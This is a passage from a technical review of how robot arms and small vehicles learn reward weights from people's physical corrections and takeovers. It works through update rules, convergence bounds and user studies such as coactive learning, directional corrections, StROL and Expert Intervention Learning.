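For the user study, Losey and colleagues recruited twelve members of the Berkeley community, aged 18 to 30. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the JACO2 arm before. Each participant used both rules on two tasks, in counterbalanced order. The robot's objective had three features: path length, distance from the table and the orientation of the cup. In the first task, only the table weight was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the second, the orientation weight was also wrong, so the robot held the cup at the wrong angle as well. As in the earlier study, the researchers set the true objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

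| Measure | Only the table weight wrong | Both weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Table-distance error of the final learned path | One-at-a-time worse (p < 0.001) | One-at-a-time better (p < 0.0001) |
| Cup-angle error of the final learned path | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
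| Force and interaction time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect on the cup angle held across both tasks (F(1,81) = 11.30, p < 0.01), as did the reduction in wrong-direction updates for the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and the table weight (F(1,81) = 22.02), both with p < 0.0001. One-at-a-time updating lowered the regret of the final learned path only when both weights were wrong. The choice of rule had no significant main effect on the regret of the path the arm actually followed during the task.

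The dot product θ* · θ̂ measures how well the learned weights match the true ones, but it can miss unintended learning. In the running example, it is 0.1 for both (0.2, 0.05) and (0.2, 0), because an error in a feature whose true weight is zero does not change the dot product. The separate errors for table and cup are more informative.

Surprisingly, when only the table weight needed fixing, the one-at-a-time rule, which was designed to isolate the intended feature, did worse on that feature than the all-at-once rule. This is probably because the one-at-a-time rule updates only the feature that changes most at each time step. Someone lowering the cup also tilts it, and when the tilt is the larger change, the one-at-a-time robot learns nothing about the table, while the all-at-once robot learns something about it at every step. Pushing force and duration did not differ significantly between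 the robots, so participants apparently did not make up for the lost updates. When both weights were wrong, an attempt to straighten the cup could also raise it and undo what the all-at-once robot had learned about height.

The published data fit this explanation but cannot confirm it. The table error is an absolute difference, so carrying the cup too low scores as badly as carrying it too high. One-at-a-time reduced the number of wrong-direction updates in both tasks, so an increase in those updates did not cause the reversal. The remaining explanations are too few updates in the right direction or an overshoot. Losey and colleagues suggest only that isolating one feature helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex, and they leave open which rule is better for simple tasks.

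The simulation also involved only one wrong weight, and the one-at-a-time method performed better there. But the simulated person intervened whenever the robot's error passed a threshold, whereas a participant could decide that the cup was low enough and let go.

In the survey, participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they meant to change (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031) and as requiring less undoing (F(1,33) = 10.35, p < 0.01). They did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it. The researchers had told them which rule the robot was using and how the two rules differed, so expectations may have influenced the ratings. Participants may also have adapted their pushes to the rule, although nobody instructed them to correct one feature at a time.

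### Keeping track of uncertainty

If a robot already has a reliable estimate of one feature's weight, it has less reason to change that weight after an imprecise push. The rules so far can't account for how reliable an estimate is, because they keep only a single estimate of the weights. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) adds a covariance matrix P, which records how uncertain each weight is and how errors in different weights are correlated.

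They treat the weights as the hidden state of a Kalman filter. The person's weights may drift a little between corrections, with covariance M, and the feature counts of the corrected path contain noise with covariance N. A matrix H describes how the feature counts of the best path respond to small changes in the weights, so its columns are the directions J_i from the one-at-a-time derivation. After each correction, the robot computes

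K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹

θ̂ ← θ̂ + KΔΦ

P ← (I − KH)(P + M).

The gain matrix K replaces the step size α. For one update in the running example, suppose each feature count rises one-for-one with its own weight, the person's weights do not drift, and the noise variance is 1 for each feature. The robot starts out unsure about the table but fairly confident that closeness to the person doesn't matter.

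| | Closeness to the table | Closeness to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before the push | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gain | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 | 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09 |
| Feature difference | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Change in weight | 0.2 | about 0.009 |
| Variance after the push | 0.5 | about 0.09 |

The accidental change shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.009, while the table weight moves as far as before. The next push will move the table weight with a gain of only one third so, unlike with a fixed α, the steps get smaller as evidence accumulates.

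This protection comes entirely from the robot's beliefs before the push. If both variances start at 1, both gains are 0.5 and the filter gives (0.2, 0.05), the same answer as the all-at-once update. The filter also assumes that the noise averages to zero, so it cannot correct for someone who always drags the mug inwards. The formula for P does not contain the correction, so a push that the robot's features explain poorly reduces its uncertainty as much as one they explain well. Bobu and colleagues instead lower the robot's confidence in poorly explained pushes.

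Losey and O'Malley say that a correction only has to improve the robot's path, but their filter's observation model assumes that the person was aiming for the best path. If someone nudges the mug halfway down and expects the robot to work out the rest, the filter treats the halfway point as the target.

Knowing P lets the robot seek out informative corrections by choosing a starting position or virtual scene that it expects to reduce its uncertainty. A scene with the laptop far from the planned path wouldn't help, because local corrections to that path don't change the laptop feature. Knowing P also lets the robot plan cautiously once the person has stopped correcting it. It can consider weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and choose the path with the best worst case. This can be too cautious. With the tabulated numbers, the robot still can't exclude a negative weight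 on closeness to the table, so among the three paths of the running example it would go back to the original high one.

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation. A robot carried coffee through 48 possible arrangements of its starting position, a laptop and a table, while a simulated person moved one waypoint at a time towards the path they wanted. The filter produced lower estimation error and lower regret than the ordinary update, even though these corrections broke its assumption of Gaussian noise. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers matched the ordinary rule's step size to the filter's average gain. When one weight was already nearly right and the other unknown, a robot that also chose its own arrangements did especially well. No one has yet tested whether the side effects of real people's corrections are small enough, or varied enough, for the filter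 to handle.

### Extending a correction to the rest of the path

Even a clean correction can produce accidental feature changes when the robot fills in the rest of the path. Zhang and Dragan (2018) study this step separately in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*. In their setting, the person watches the whole motion, picks one waypoint and moves the arm to where it should have been at that point. The robot then looks for the path that passes exactly through the corrected waypoint, keeps the same start and goal, and otherwise differs as little as possible from the original.

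The matrix A again defines "as little as possible". On the five-waypoint path from the previous section, lowering the middle waypoint by 15 centimetres moves no other waypoint under the Euclidean norm (A equal to the identity). Under the velocity norm, it also lowers the two neighbouring waypoints by 10 centimetres and the outer two by 5. If there is a laptop beneath the second waypoint, the velocity norm therefore brings the mug 10 centimetres closer to it, and the robot raises its weight on being near laptops even though the person never touched that part of the path.

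The velocity norm also makes the update larger. The waypoints in the example move 45 centimetres in total instead of 15, so a feature that adds up height along the path changes three times as much. When Zhang and Dragan tuned the step size for each norm, they accordingly found that norms with wider effects worked best with smaller steps. They also tried a Gaussian kernel, whose width sets how far a correction spreads.

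They simulated environments that varied in the number of object types and the number of objects of each type, generating 25 for every combination. Wide spreading gave lower costs in simple scenes. Narrow spreading became more effective as scenes became more crowded, because wide corrections were more likely to change the weights of unrelated features. The velocity norm still compared fairly well with the Euclidean norm, except in scenes with both heavy clutter and many feature types.

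In the user study, 26 Berkeley students (15 with technical backgrounds) taught a JACO2 arm to keep a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Each participant used both norms and could give up to five corrections with each. The researchers assigned each person to one of two environments, and either let them choose where to make a correction or told them to pick the point of largest error.

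The velocity norm led to lower cost (F(1,277) = 48.33, p < 0.0001). Its advantage was significant in one environment and marginal in the other, although the researchers had designed the two environments so that one might favour more local corrections. Student participants also rated the velocity norm higher for how well the reconstructed path matched the one they had in mind (F(1,22) = 37.12, p < 0.0001). This rating is valuable because the other methods all rely on an intended trajectory without checking with people that they intended it. Participants also found the robot's responses easier to anticipate with this norm (F(1,22) = 25.20, p < 0.0001). Those who chose their own correction points achieved lower costs than those told to pick the largest error (p = 0.041), which suggests that people are good at judging where to intervene.

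The main limitation, which Zhang and Dragan acknowledge, is that the robot has to choose one norm before it has information about how far the person wanted the change to spread. Their participants had also seen the optimal path in advance, so they had a definite shape to compare the reconstruction with.

### Interpreting several pushes together

Some side effects occur because the person has to make corrections one at a time, rather than because of slips of the hand or the reconstruction. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) describe two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet area squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push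 alone will infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

Li and colleagues drop the assumption that corrections are independent given the weights. They deform the path with each push in turn, which produces a series of paths ξ_H¹ to ξ_Hᴷ, and score the whole series under a candidate θ:

D(θ) = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξ_Hᵗ; θ) − λ Σ ‖u_Hᵗ‖².

The first sum rewards good paths at every stage, with δ controlling how much the earlier ones count. The second penalises effort, so a candidate θ becomes less plausible if it makes some of the pushes unnecessary. The robot compares D(θ) with D*(θ), the best score that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights, and takes the likelihood of the series of pushes to be about exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)). A candidate therefore loses probability when different pushes would have scored much higher under its weights.

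In the running example, suppose the robot initially considers two candidates equally likely: the true weights, (0.5, 0), and a rival, (0.5, 0.5), that also rewards closeness to the person. For simplicity, set δ = 1, ignore effort and assume that any push could have put the mug on the close path, which is the best one under both candidates. After the first push, the intended path earns 0.1 less than the best possible reward under the true weights and 0.35 less under the rival, so the true weights are now about 56 per cent likely.

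The person's second push moves the mug back out without raising it, to Φ = (0.6, 0.3). The total shortfalls grow to 0.2 and 0.75, and the probability of the true weights rises to about 63 per cent, because someone who wanted the mug nearby would be unlikely to give up closeness twice.

Finding D*(θ) takes the most computation because it requires a search over when and how to push. Li and colleagues run this search in advance for a set of candidate weights and store the results, so the robot only has to compute D(θ) during the task. This works when there are few candidates, but the stored values would not be enough for a continuous range of weights or a starting plan that the designers did not foresee.

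They compared the method with one that treats each push independently and one that waits and uses only the final path. Fifteen people first used the arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final-path method was much less accurate.

Nine people then did the grocery-bag task with two real Franka Emika Panda arms, each giving five episodes of corrections. The robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates. It succeeded in 82.22 per cent of episodes when it considered the pushes as a sequence, 53.33 per cent when it used only the final path and 31.11 per cent when it treated each push independently. The last result is no better than guessing, which would succeed in a third of episodes.

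The failure is striking, but the task was built to produce it, because no single push could both move the bag towards the right place and preserve its shape. The study had only 45 episodes, and its main measure was whether the robot identified the reward, not whether it then reduced people's effort. Li and colleagues also did not test a one-at-a-time learner, which might have worked if each push changed the bag's position more than its shape.

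### When every push changes both features

All four remedies need a difference between the intended change and the accidental one, whether in size, prior confidence, distance along the path or a later push. Sometimes the corrections contain no such difference. Ngui and colleagues placed a cup next to a laptop and generated corrections that moved the robot away from the laptop, and so away from the cup too. Their task was to learn a new feature rather than the weight of a known one, but the ambiguity is the same. All the models they trained on these corrections learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, rather than the laptop specifically.

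When the researchers instead moved the laptop and kept the robot's motion and the cup the same, their model with hand-built inputs for the gripper's position relative to each object recovered a feature close to the true one. Two models that had to learn these relations marked too wide an area as bad, and an earlier method that received less information about the scene could not connect the feature with the laptop. The original corrections were equally consistent with avoiding either object, so a better update rule would not have helped with them.

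## Whether the weights converge

Even if a person's corrections separate the laptop from the cup and each one improves the robot's path, the weights might overshoot, settle on wrong values or keep moving for as long as someone keeps pushing. Several proofs address convergence, with different assumptions about the person and the planner. They also define success differently, because a robot can behave well with the wrong weights.

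### A bound on lost reward

One guarantee comes from *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012), which describes a web search engine that shows a ranking of pages and infers from the user's clicks a ranking the user would have preferred. This ranking need not be the best possible. The paper calls this setting coactive learning, and its algorithm, the preference perceptron, is the push rule with α = 1 and initial weights of zero. For a robot, each round starts with the path that is best under θ̂. The person returns a path that is better under θ*, and the robot adds the feature difference to its weights.

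The proof assumes that every correction recovers at least a fraction ρ of the reward that the robot was missing, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The robot does not have to know ρ. (Shivaswamy and Joachims call this fraction α, but this report uses α for the step size.) In the running example, the planned path earned 0.3 less than the best path and the push recovered 0.2, so ρ is two thirds.

Consider first the alignment θ*·θ̂. Each update raises it by α times the improvement θ*·ΔΦ, so after T corrections

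θ*·θ̂ = α × (sum of all improvements).

Now consider the squared length of θ̂. One update changes it to

‖θ̂ + αΔΦ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + 2α θ̂·ΔΦ + α²‖ΔΦ‖².

The middle term cannot be positive because the planned path was the best one under θ̂, so the corrected path cannot score higher under those weights. If every path's feature-count vector has length at most R, then ΔΦ has length at most 2R, and each update adds at most 4α²R² to the squared length of θ̂. After T corrections, the length of θ̂ is therefore at most 2αR√T.

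The dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so

α × (sum of all improvements) ≤ ‖θ*‖ × 2αR√T.

If the corrections kept recovering the same amount of reward, the left side would grow in proportion to T and eventually overtake the right side. The improvements therefore have to shrink on average. Cancelling α and dividing by ρT gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (ρ√T).

Four times as many corrections halve the bound, but the bound is loose. In the running example, R is about 1.2 and the length of θ* is 0.5, so the right side is about 1.8/√T. This falls below 0.3, the regret of never learning anything, only at the 37th correction, whereas the robot reached zero regret after one. Replacing 2R with the largest feature difference among the three paths lowers the 37 corrections to five.

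No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims show this with a sequence in which every round depends on a feature that no earlier round involved, so past corrections don't help.

The proof allows for some bad corrections. When corrections fall short of the required improvement, the average shortfall divided by ρ is added to the regret bound. Random errors are less of a problem because the required improvement only has to hold on average over the person's choices, and the bound then applies to expected regret. If the shortfall is consistent, the bound stays above a fixed positive value however many corrections the person makes.

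Shivaswamy and Joachims also checked how often the feedback is an improvement, using recorded searches by 16 undergraduates. The rankings they inferred from clicks were better than the original on about 60 per cent of queries and worse on about 10 per cent. This result needs testing on robot arms before it is applied to them, because the remote-control corrections in *Q-OIL* were often no improvement.

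*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021), a later framework for robotics, derives the same update by gradient descent on a convex loss. But its general bound is vacuous for this update, so it has to use the coactive proof to recover the √T growth in total regret.

### Good behaviour with the wrong weights

The bound limits lost reward but not the error in θ̂. After one push in the running example, the robot takes the best of the three paths. The person has no reason to push again, so the mistaken weight of 0.05 on closeness to the person remains.

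The bound holds even if the weights don't converge, because the proof makes no assumption about how the scenes vary from round to round. If a new scene exposes a wrong weight, the robot loses reward and the person corrects it, and the bound already covers that loss. But the bound limits only the average loss. A robot could make a thousand good trips and then do something its owner hates in the first scene where it has to trade off closeness to the person against closeness to the table.

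### Which steps fail during a task

The proof assumes that the planned path is the best one under θ̂, but the trajectory optimisers described earlier only find paths that no small shift improves. Suppose that after the first push the optimiser finds nothing better and keeps the original path. The person repeats the push, and now θ̂·ΔΦ = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.085. This is positive, so the weights already favoured the intended path and the search failed to find it. The robot still lengthens θ̂, and if this keeps happening, the length can grow in proportion to T instead of √T, which makes the bound useless.

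Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, repair this step. Their expert improves a solution through a series of small changes, each worth at least κ. The learner updates on the last version in the series that it rates below its own solution, which makes θ̂·ΔΦ negative again. They bound the expert's effort instead of regret. For the ordinary perceptron, the average number of changes per problem is at most 2R‖θ*‖/(κ√T). If the learner multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert made, the bound improves to 4R²‖θ*‖²/(κ²T), so the total number of changes stays below a constant for any number of problems.

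The push rule has a similar effect, though not by design, because longer pushes move the weights further. But the better bound does not carry over to it, because that bound relies on each of the expert's changes improving the solution by at least κ. A person pushing steadily on a stiff robot arm may improve nothing after the first moment.

Readings of the person's force can also arrive faster than new plans. The robot then updates θ̂ several times against a path that was optimal under older weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims analyse this case as a learner that changes its weights only every k rounds, and the regret term grows by a factor of √k. Twenty-five readings per plan would make the bound five times as large, without changing how it scales with the number of rounds.

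Corrections that make the path worse are harder to excuse. In the grocery-bag task of Li and colleagues, the first push can do this when taken alone, because it squeezes the bag. Improvement is also measured on the path that the robot reconstructs, so a sensible push can become a bad correction if the deformation spreads over a laptop. A lack of intervention does not always mean zero regret either, because someone who tolerates a slightly wrong path adds a shortfall every time they let it pass.

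A further complication comes from fixing one of the weights, as Losey and colleagues do with path length. In the proof above α cancels, because stretching every weight equally changes nothing about the plan. With one weight fixed, the size of the others matters. The argument then has to follow the squared error ‖θ* − θ̂‖², which one update changes by

α²‖ΔΦ‖² − 2α(θ* − θ̂)·ΔΦ.

Summing this over T corrections bounds the average improvement by ‖θ* − θ̂⁰‖²/(2αT) + 2αR², where θ̂⁰ is the starting estimate. The second term does not shrink with T. For α = 0.5 in the running example, it is about 1.45, far above the largest possible loss on any of the three paths, 0.3, so the bound is uninformative. A designer can restore the 1/√T rate by making α smaller as the number of corrections grows, but the robot then responds less and less to each push.

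All these results also concern long sequences. A 15-second task contains a handful of corrections, and by the last one the robot may have little path left to improve.

### Coactive learning on a robot arm

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied the preference perceptron to Baxter, a robot with two seven-joint arms. They used 16 grocery checkout tasks in which the robot moved items past other objects and people. For example, the robot should keep a knife well away from a bystander and move a heavy item around a fragile one rather than over it.

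The robot sampled a set of collision-free paths and ranked them by θ̂·Φ. The person could watch them in order in a simulator and click on the first one that was better than the top-ranked path. They could also put the arm into a mode that cancels gravity and move a single waypoint by hand. Neither method required the person to show the ideal path.

The proof's optimality step holds exactly for clicked paths, because they come from the list the robot has just sorted. A path with a hand-moved waypoint was not on that list and could score higher than everything on it under the current weights. Jain and colleagues recommend moving waypoints when the top paths are all bad but in the right order, a case where this can happen.

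The reward used by Jain and colleagues had 75 features for the arm's posture, the object's motion and its distance from the surroundings, compared with two or three features in the Berkeley studies. It also had weights for pairs of object properties, such as sharp and fragile, so a correction involving one fragile object could affect how the robot treated another. They report that the robot learned good paths for individual tasks from a few corrections, and that the learning carried over to new tasks.

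*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2015), the longer account, added a second two-armed robot, the PR2. Users again viewed the paths in simulation before giving feedback, because the robot's first proposals could be far from acceptable. Bajcsy and colleagues gave up this protection by updating the weights during the task. The coactive feedback experiments support the claim that slightly better paths are enough to teach a robot useful behaviour, but they cannot show whether its weights approach θ*, because nobody can observe a real user's θ*.

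### Learning only the direction

A push of fixed size gets riskier as the robot improves. A 10-centimetre downward push helps when the mug is far too high, but when the mug is only 2 centimetres too high, the same push carries it well past the target and makes the path worse, even though the person pushed in the right direction.

In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) ignore the size of a correction and assume only that a small movement in its direction would improve the path under the true weights θ*. At any point short of the ideal path, half of all possible inputs meet this condition.

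Each correction then gives a linear inequality on the weights, whose boundary is a hyperplane (with two weights, a straight line). For the push in the running example, the inequality is

0.4θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ > 0,

where θ₁ is the weight on closeness to the table and θ₂ the weight on closeness to the person. (Jin and colleagues calculate the coefficients from the immediate effect of a tiny nudge. The whole-path difference ΔΦ gives the same line if the features change linearly.) Suppose the robot knows at the start that both weights lie between −1 and 1, so that the possible weights form a square. The line enters at the top at (−0.25, 1), passes through the centre and leaves at the bottom at (0.25, −1). The robot discards everything to its left. That removes weights such as (−0.5, 0), which favour a high mug, and keeps both the true weights (0.5, 0) and the rival (0.5, 0.5).

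The line always passes through the current estimate, θ̂, because the planned path is already optimal under those weights, so a tiny nudge doesn't change its reward under them. The path only needs to be locally optimal, so this argument requires less of the planner than the coactive proof does. But when there are several locally optimal paths, the person has to steer consistently towards one of them.

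Each cut goes through the estimate, so placing the estimate near the middle of the remaining region ensures that every cut removes a good share of it. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With r weights, each correction then removes at least 1/r of the volume. The example has two weights, so each correction removes at least half the area, and nine corrections reduce it from 4 to less than 0.01. The first new estimate is exactly (0.5, 0), the person's true weights, but this is a coincidence due largely to the symmetry of the square.

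Jin and colleagues conclude from the shrinking volume that the estimate converges to the true weights, and they give a maximum number of corrections for any chosen accuracy. The volume result is sound, but a small volume does not guarantee a small error. If every push changed the two features in the same four-to-one ratio, all the cuts would be parallel. The region could then shrink to a thin strip along the line 0.4θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ = 0.2, where θ₂ could still be anything from −1 to 1. To guarantee a small error, the corrections have to vary enough to cut the region in every direction.

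A single intervention in the wrong direction is much worse. If the first intervention is an accidental upward bump with ΔΦ = (−0.4, −0.1), the robot keeps the left half of the square, moves its estimate to (−0.5, 0) and permanently discards θ*. When the person then repeatedly pushes the mug down correctly, the estimate moves to (−0.25, 0), then (−0.125, 0), and approaches zero without becoming positive, so the robot continues to prefer the high path. The ordinary push rule recovers from the same bump after two correct pushes. The bump moves its weights to (−0.2, −0.05), the first correct push returns them to zero, and the second moves them to (0.2, 0.05).

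To tolerate mistaken corrections, Jin and colleagues average several before each cut, so that only the average has to point the right way. If each correction is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of making ten cuts without a mistake is about 35 per cent when each cut uses one correction. Using the majority of three equal-sized corrections for each cut raises the chance to about 75 per cent but requires 30 corrections. Averaging does not help when a person's errors all lean the same way.

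### Testing directional corrections

Jin and colleagues first simulated perfect directional corrections for a swinging pendulum with four reward weights and a two-link arm with five. Their formula allowed up to 55 corrections for the pendulum and 83 for the arm, and the estimates converged to the true weights in both cases.

The pendulum experiments also tested the push rule with corrections of three fixed sizes. It learned fastest with the largest, 0.00125, but after about 30 corrections its regret and path error jumped, probably because the corrections had begun to overshoot. At 0.001, regret and path error went to zero while the weights settled on values other than θ*, which the coactive bound permits. At 0.0008, learning was slow. The directional method reached the true weights at every size, but it was given the error-free directions it assumes.

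Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's engineering college then used a keyboard to teach two simulated robots: an arm that had to reach around an obstacle and a quadrotor that had to fly through a gate. Each person played five rounds with each robot using each method, and a round counted as failed if the person needed more than 20 corrections for the arm or 15 for the quadrotor.

| Measure | Directional | Push rule |
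|---|---|---|
| Arm: successful rounds | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Arm: corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor: successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor: corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were significant, with p about 0.03 for the success rates and far smaller for the numbers of corrections. The comparison may favor the directional method, because the push rule took the size of a correction from how long the person held a key, which is a poor substitute for feeling how hard one is pushing an arm. Success meant getting past the obstacle or through the gate. Many different weights can achieve that, so three or four corrections were enough, although they were far too few to determine five or seven weights.

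In one trial, a novice got a real quadrotor through a gate after three corrections. In all of these experiments, the robot restarted its motion after each update. Jin and colleagues also describe a version that replans from the robot's current position. They say the theory still applies, but they did not test this version.

### Training the update rule to converge

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, keep the additive rule and try to make it converge for a wider range of pushes. They treat learning as a dynamical system, a process whose state changes step by step according to a fixed rule. The state is the estimate θ̂, and θ* is the point it should settle at. An update brings the estimate closer if

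α²‖g‖² − 2α(θ* − θ̂)·g < 0,

where g is whatever the rule adds before multiplying by α. For the push rule, g is ΔΦ and the left side is the change in squared error from the fixed-weight argument. Mehta and colleagues call the set of human actions that satisfy the condition a basin of attraction.

The running example starts well inside it. The first push reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.0925, and an identical second push would reduce it to 0.02. An identical third push would raise it to 0.0325 because the weights would overshoot. A third push in the same direction would still reduce the error if it were at most about 70 per cent as strong.

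StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) adds a correction term ĝ to the original g. A neural network computes ĝ from the robot's state, both agents' actions and the current estimate. Before the robot interacts with anyone, training samples possible values of θ* from a prior that the designer supplies, finds the human action that would best teach each value, and adds noise to that action. It then adjusts the network to make the left side of the condition as negative as possible over all the samples.

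The network's output can never be longer than g, so it can double an update or cancel it, but it cannot replace the person's input altogether. Cancelling is useful when the weights are nearly right, because the ordinary rule still responds in full to an accidental bump.

Mehta and colleagues describe the inequality as a sufficient condition for convergence, but an error can shrink at every step and still level off above zero. The training doesn't guarantee the inequality either. It minimises a sum, so large gains on some samples can offset failures on others, and the samples come from simulated people. StROL is therefore better described as a learning rule trained for likely users than as one proven to converge.

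Two simulations show how widely the practice applies. In one, a robot car estimated whether each of 250 simulated drivers behind it wanted to change lanes and pass. In the other, 100 simulated people taught a robot arm which of two objects to reach for and which to avoid. The alternatives included the plain gradient rule, the one-at-a-time rule and a method that ignores pushes unrelated to any known feature.

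| Simulated people | Driving: error in weights | Arm: regret |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in training | StROL lowest | StROL lowest |
| Noisier and more biased | No significant difference from most alternatives | StROL still lowest |
| Preferences from an unexpected prior | Similar to the alternatives | No significant difference from the three existing rules |

A network that learned the update rule from scratch did comparatively well in the driving task but not with the arm, which suggests that the original g is worth keeping for harder problems.

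Twelve people at Virginia Tech then corrected a Franka Emika Panda arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher. They watched the ideal path and then taught the arm three tasks, each with three or four features. StROL led to significantly less correction time and significantly lower regret than the one-at-a-time rule and the method that ignores unrelated pushes (p < 0.05 for both measures). Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive. With the other two methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time with little effect, and some gave up after a few attempts.

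The prior contributed a good deal of information to this result. It had three or four peaks, and two of them matched the first two tasks. Only the third task required something the robot had no reason to expect, and the main comparisons average over all three. A strong correction term also makes unusual preferences harder to teach, because it pulls θ̂ towards likely ones. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the designer to choose the strength of the correction.

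A simpler robot could have stored the three or four likely objectives and switched between them when pushed. Losey and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Yin and colleagues that does this. The study did not include such a robot, so it is unclear how much of StROL's advantage came from reshaping the update rule and how much from having the likely objectives in advance.

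## What the timing of an intervention reveals

The push rule changes the weights only while someone is pushing, so a person who watches the mug travel halfway across the room before pushing it down teaches the robot roughly the same thing as a person who pushes at the start. But the person who waited tolerated half the journey before something made them step in. Several methods treat both the tolerance and the moment it ended as evidence. Most of these methods come from work on takeovers, where a person supervises a robot much as a driver supervises cruise control, and most learn something other than reward weights.

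### Learning from what people allow

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the supervisor regards a set of state-action combinations as good enough. While the robot stays inside this set, the supervisor leaves it alone, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the robot leaves the set, the supervisor takes over, steers it back and returns control.

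Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives each state x and action a a score C(x, a), which depends on weights θ. The score works like a cost, so the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. Each phase of the supervision puts a constraint on it, where B is a fixed threshold and a_H is the human's action:

- while the person allows the robot to continue, C(x, a) ≤ B;
- just before a takeover, C(x, a) > B;
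- during the takeover, C(x, a_H) < C(x, a′) for every other action a′.

People usually react after the robot has gone wrong, so EIL labels a stretch before the takeover as bad. It can also label the start of the takeover as bad, since the person may be acting correctly in a state the robot should never have reached.

The running example shows how much the first two constraints can teach without any push. Suppose the person stops the planned path, with Φ = (0.2, 0.3), and on another occasion lets the intended path, with Φ = (0.6, 0.4), run to the end. Score each whole path as a constant minus θ·Φ. The intended path must then score lower than the planned one, which means that

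0.4θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ > 0.

The directional method obtained this inequality from a push. However, if the person also allows the close path, the robot cannot tell whether that path is better than the intended one, because it learns only that both are acceptable. Spencer and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They argue that the robot would have to ask the person about every state to learn the best action everywhere, whereas it can learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour more quickly.

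### From constraints to an online loss

Counting violated constraints gives a function that is hard to minimise, so EIL measures the size of each violation instead:

- allowed actions: max(0, C(x, a) − B);
- bad actions: max(0, B − C(x, a));
- takeover actions: the sum over a′ of max(0, C(x, a_H) − C(x, a′)).

The loss for round i, L_i(θ), averages the first two over the states the robot visited and adds w times the average of the third over the takeover, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. These losses are convex if the score is linear in θ. The full problem is still not convex, because new weights send the robot to new states. EIL handles this by treating the states from each completed round as fixed and choosing

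θ_{i+1} = the θ that minimises L₁(θ) + … + L_i(θ).

The longer journal account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), proves that after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting weight settings does well on the states it leads the robot to visit. Its loss there is at most that of the best fixed weights in hindsight, plus a term that shrinks towards zero.

The robot can also take a gradient step after each round and store nothing. With a linear score, the robot responds to a takeover by subtracting the features of an alternative action from those of the person's action and adding α times the difference to the reward weights. This is the push rule applied to single actions, except that the weights stop changing once the person's action scores best.

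The published losses are all zero when the score equals B for every state and action, although such a score cannot distinguish good driving from bad. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee few interventions. An implementation needs a margin between allowed and bad scores, or something similar, to rule out this solution.

Spencer and colleagues also apply their theorem to parts of the loss. With the first two terms alone, a robot can learn to stay in the good-enough set from just an emergency stop button. With only the takeover term, EIL reduces to an earlier method, HG-DAgger, which imitates the stretches that the human drove and discards the rest. A robot trained this way may copy the person's recoveries perfectly and still need constant rescuing, because its loss does not penalise getting into situations that require a takeover.

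### EIL on a small car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. The car scored each one with a weighted sum of features for leaving the track, curvature, distance to obstacles and distance to a reference path. EIL treated the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car updated its weights between short drives, so in these experiments it did not learn during a task.

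In simulation, EIL learned with less data than HG-DAgger, plain imitation of demonstrations, and DAgger, in which the expert labels every state the learner visits. The simulated supervisor suited EIL's assumptions very well, because it used hand-tuned weights on the same features as the learner and intervened whenever the score crossed a fixed threshold. An intermediate threshold worked best, since intervening too readily kept the car from visiting varied states and intervening very rarely gave it too little to learn from.

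A human supervisor then taught the real car to take a sharp right turn. The first two columns of numbers show how many samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the car steered at the end of training.

| Method | Samples with the human driving | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
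| Imitation of demonstrations | Over 1,680, without success | Over 1,680, without success | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On this turn, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much driving as EIL, so EIL's advantage in simulation did not carry over to the real car on that measure. EIL did drive more smoothly. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries and kept weaving, whereas EIL had also learned from the calm stretches when the supervisor did not intervene.

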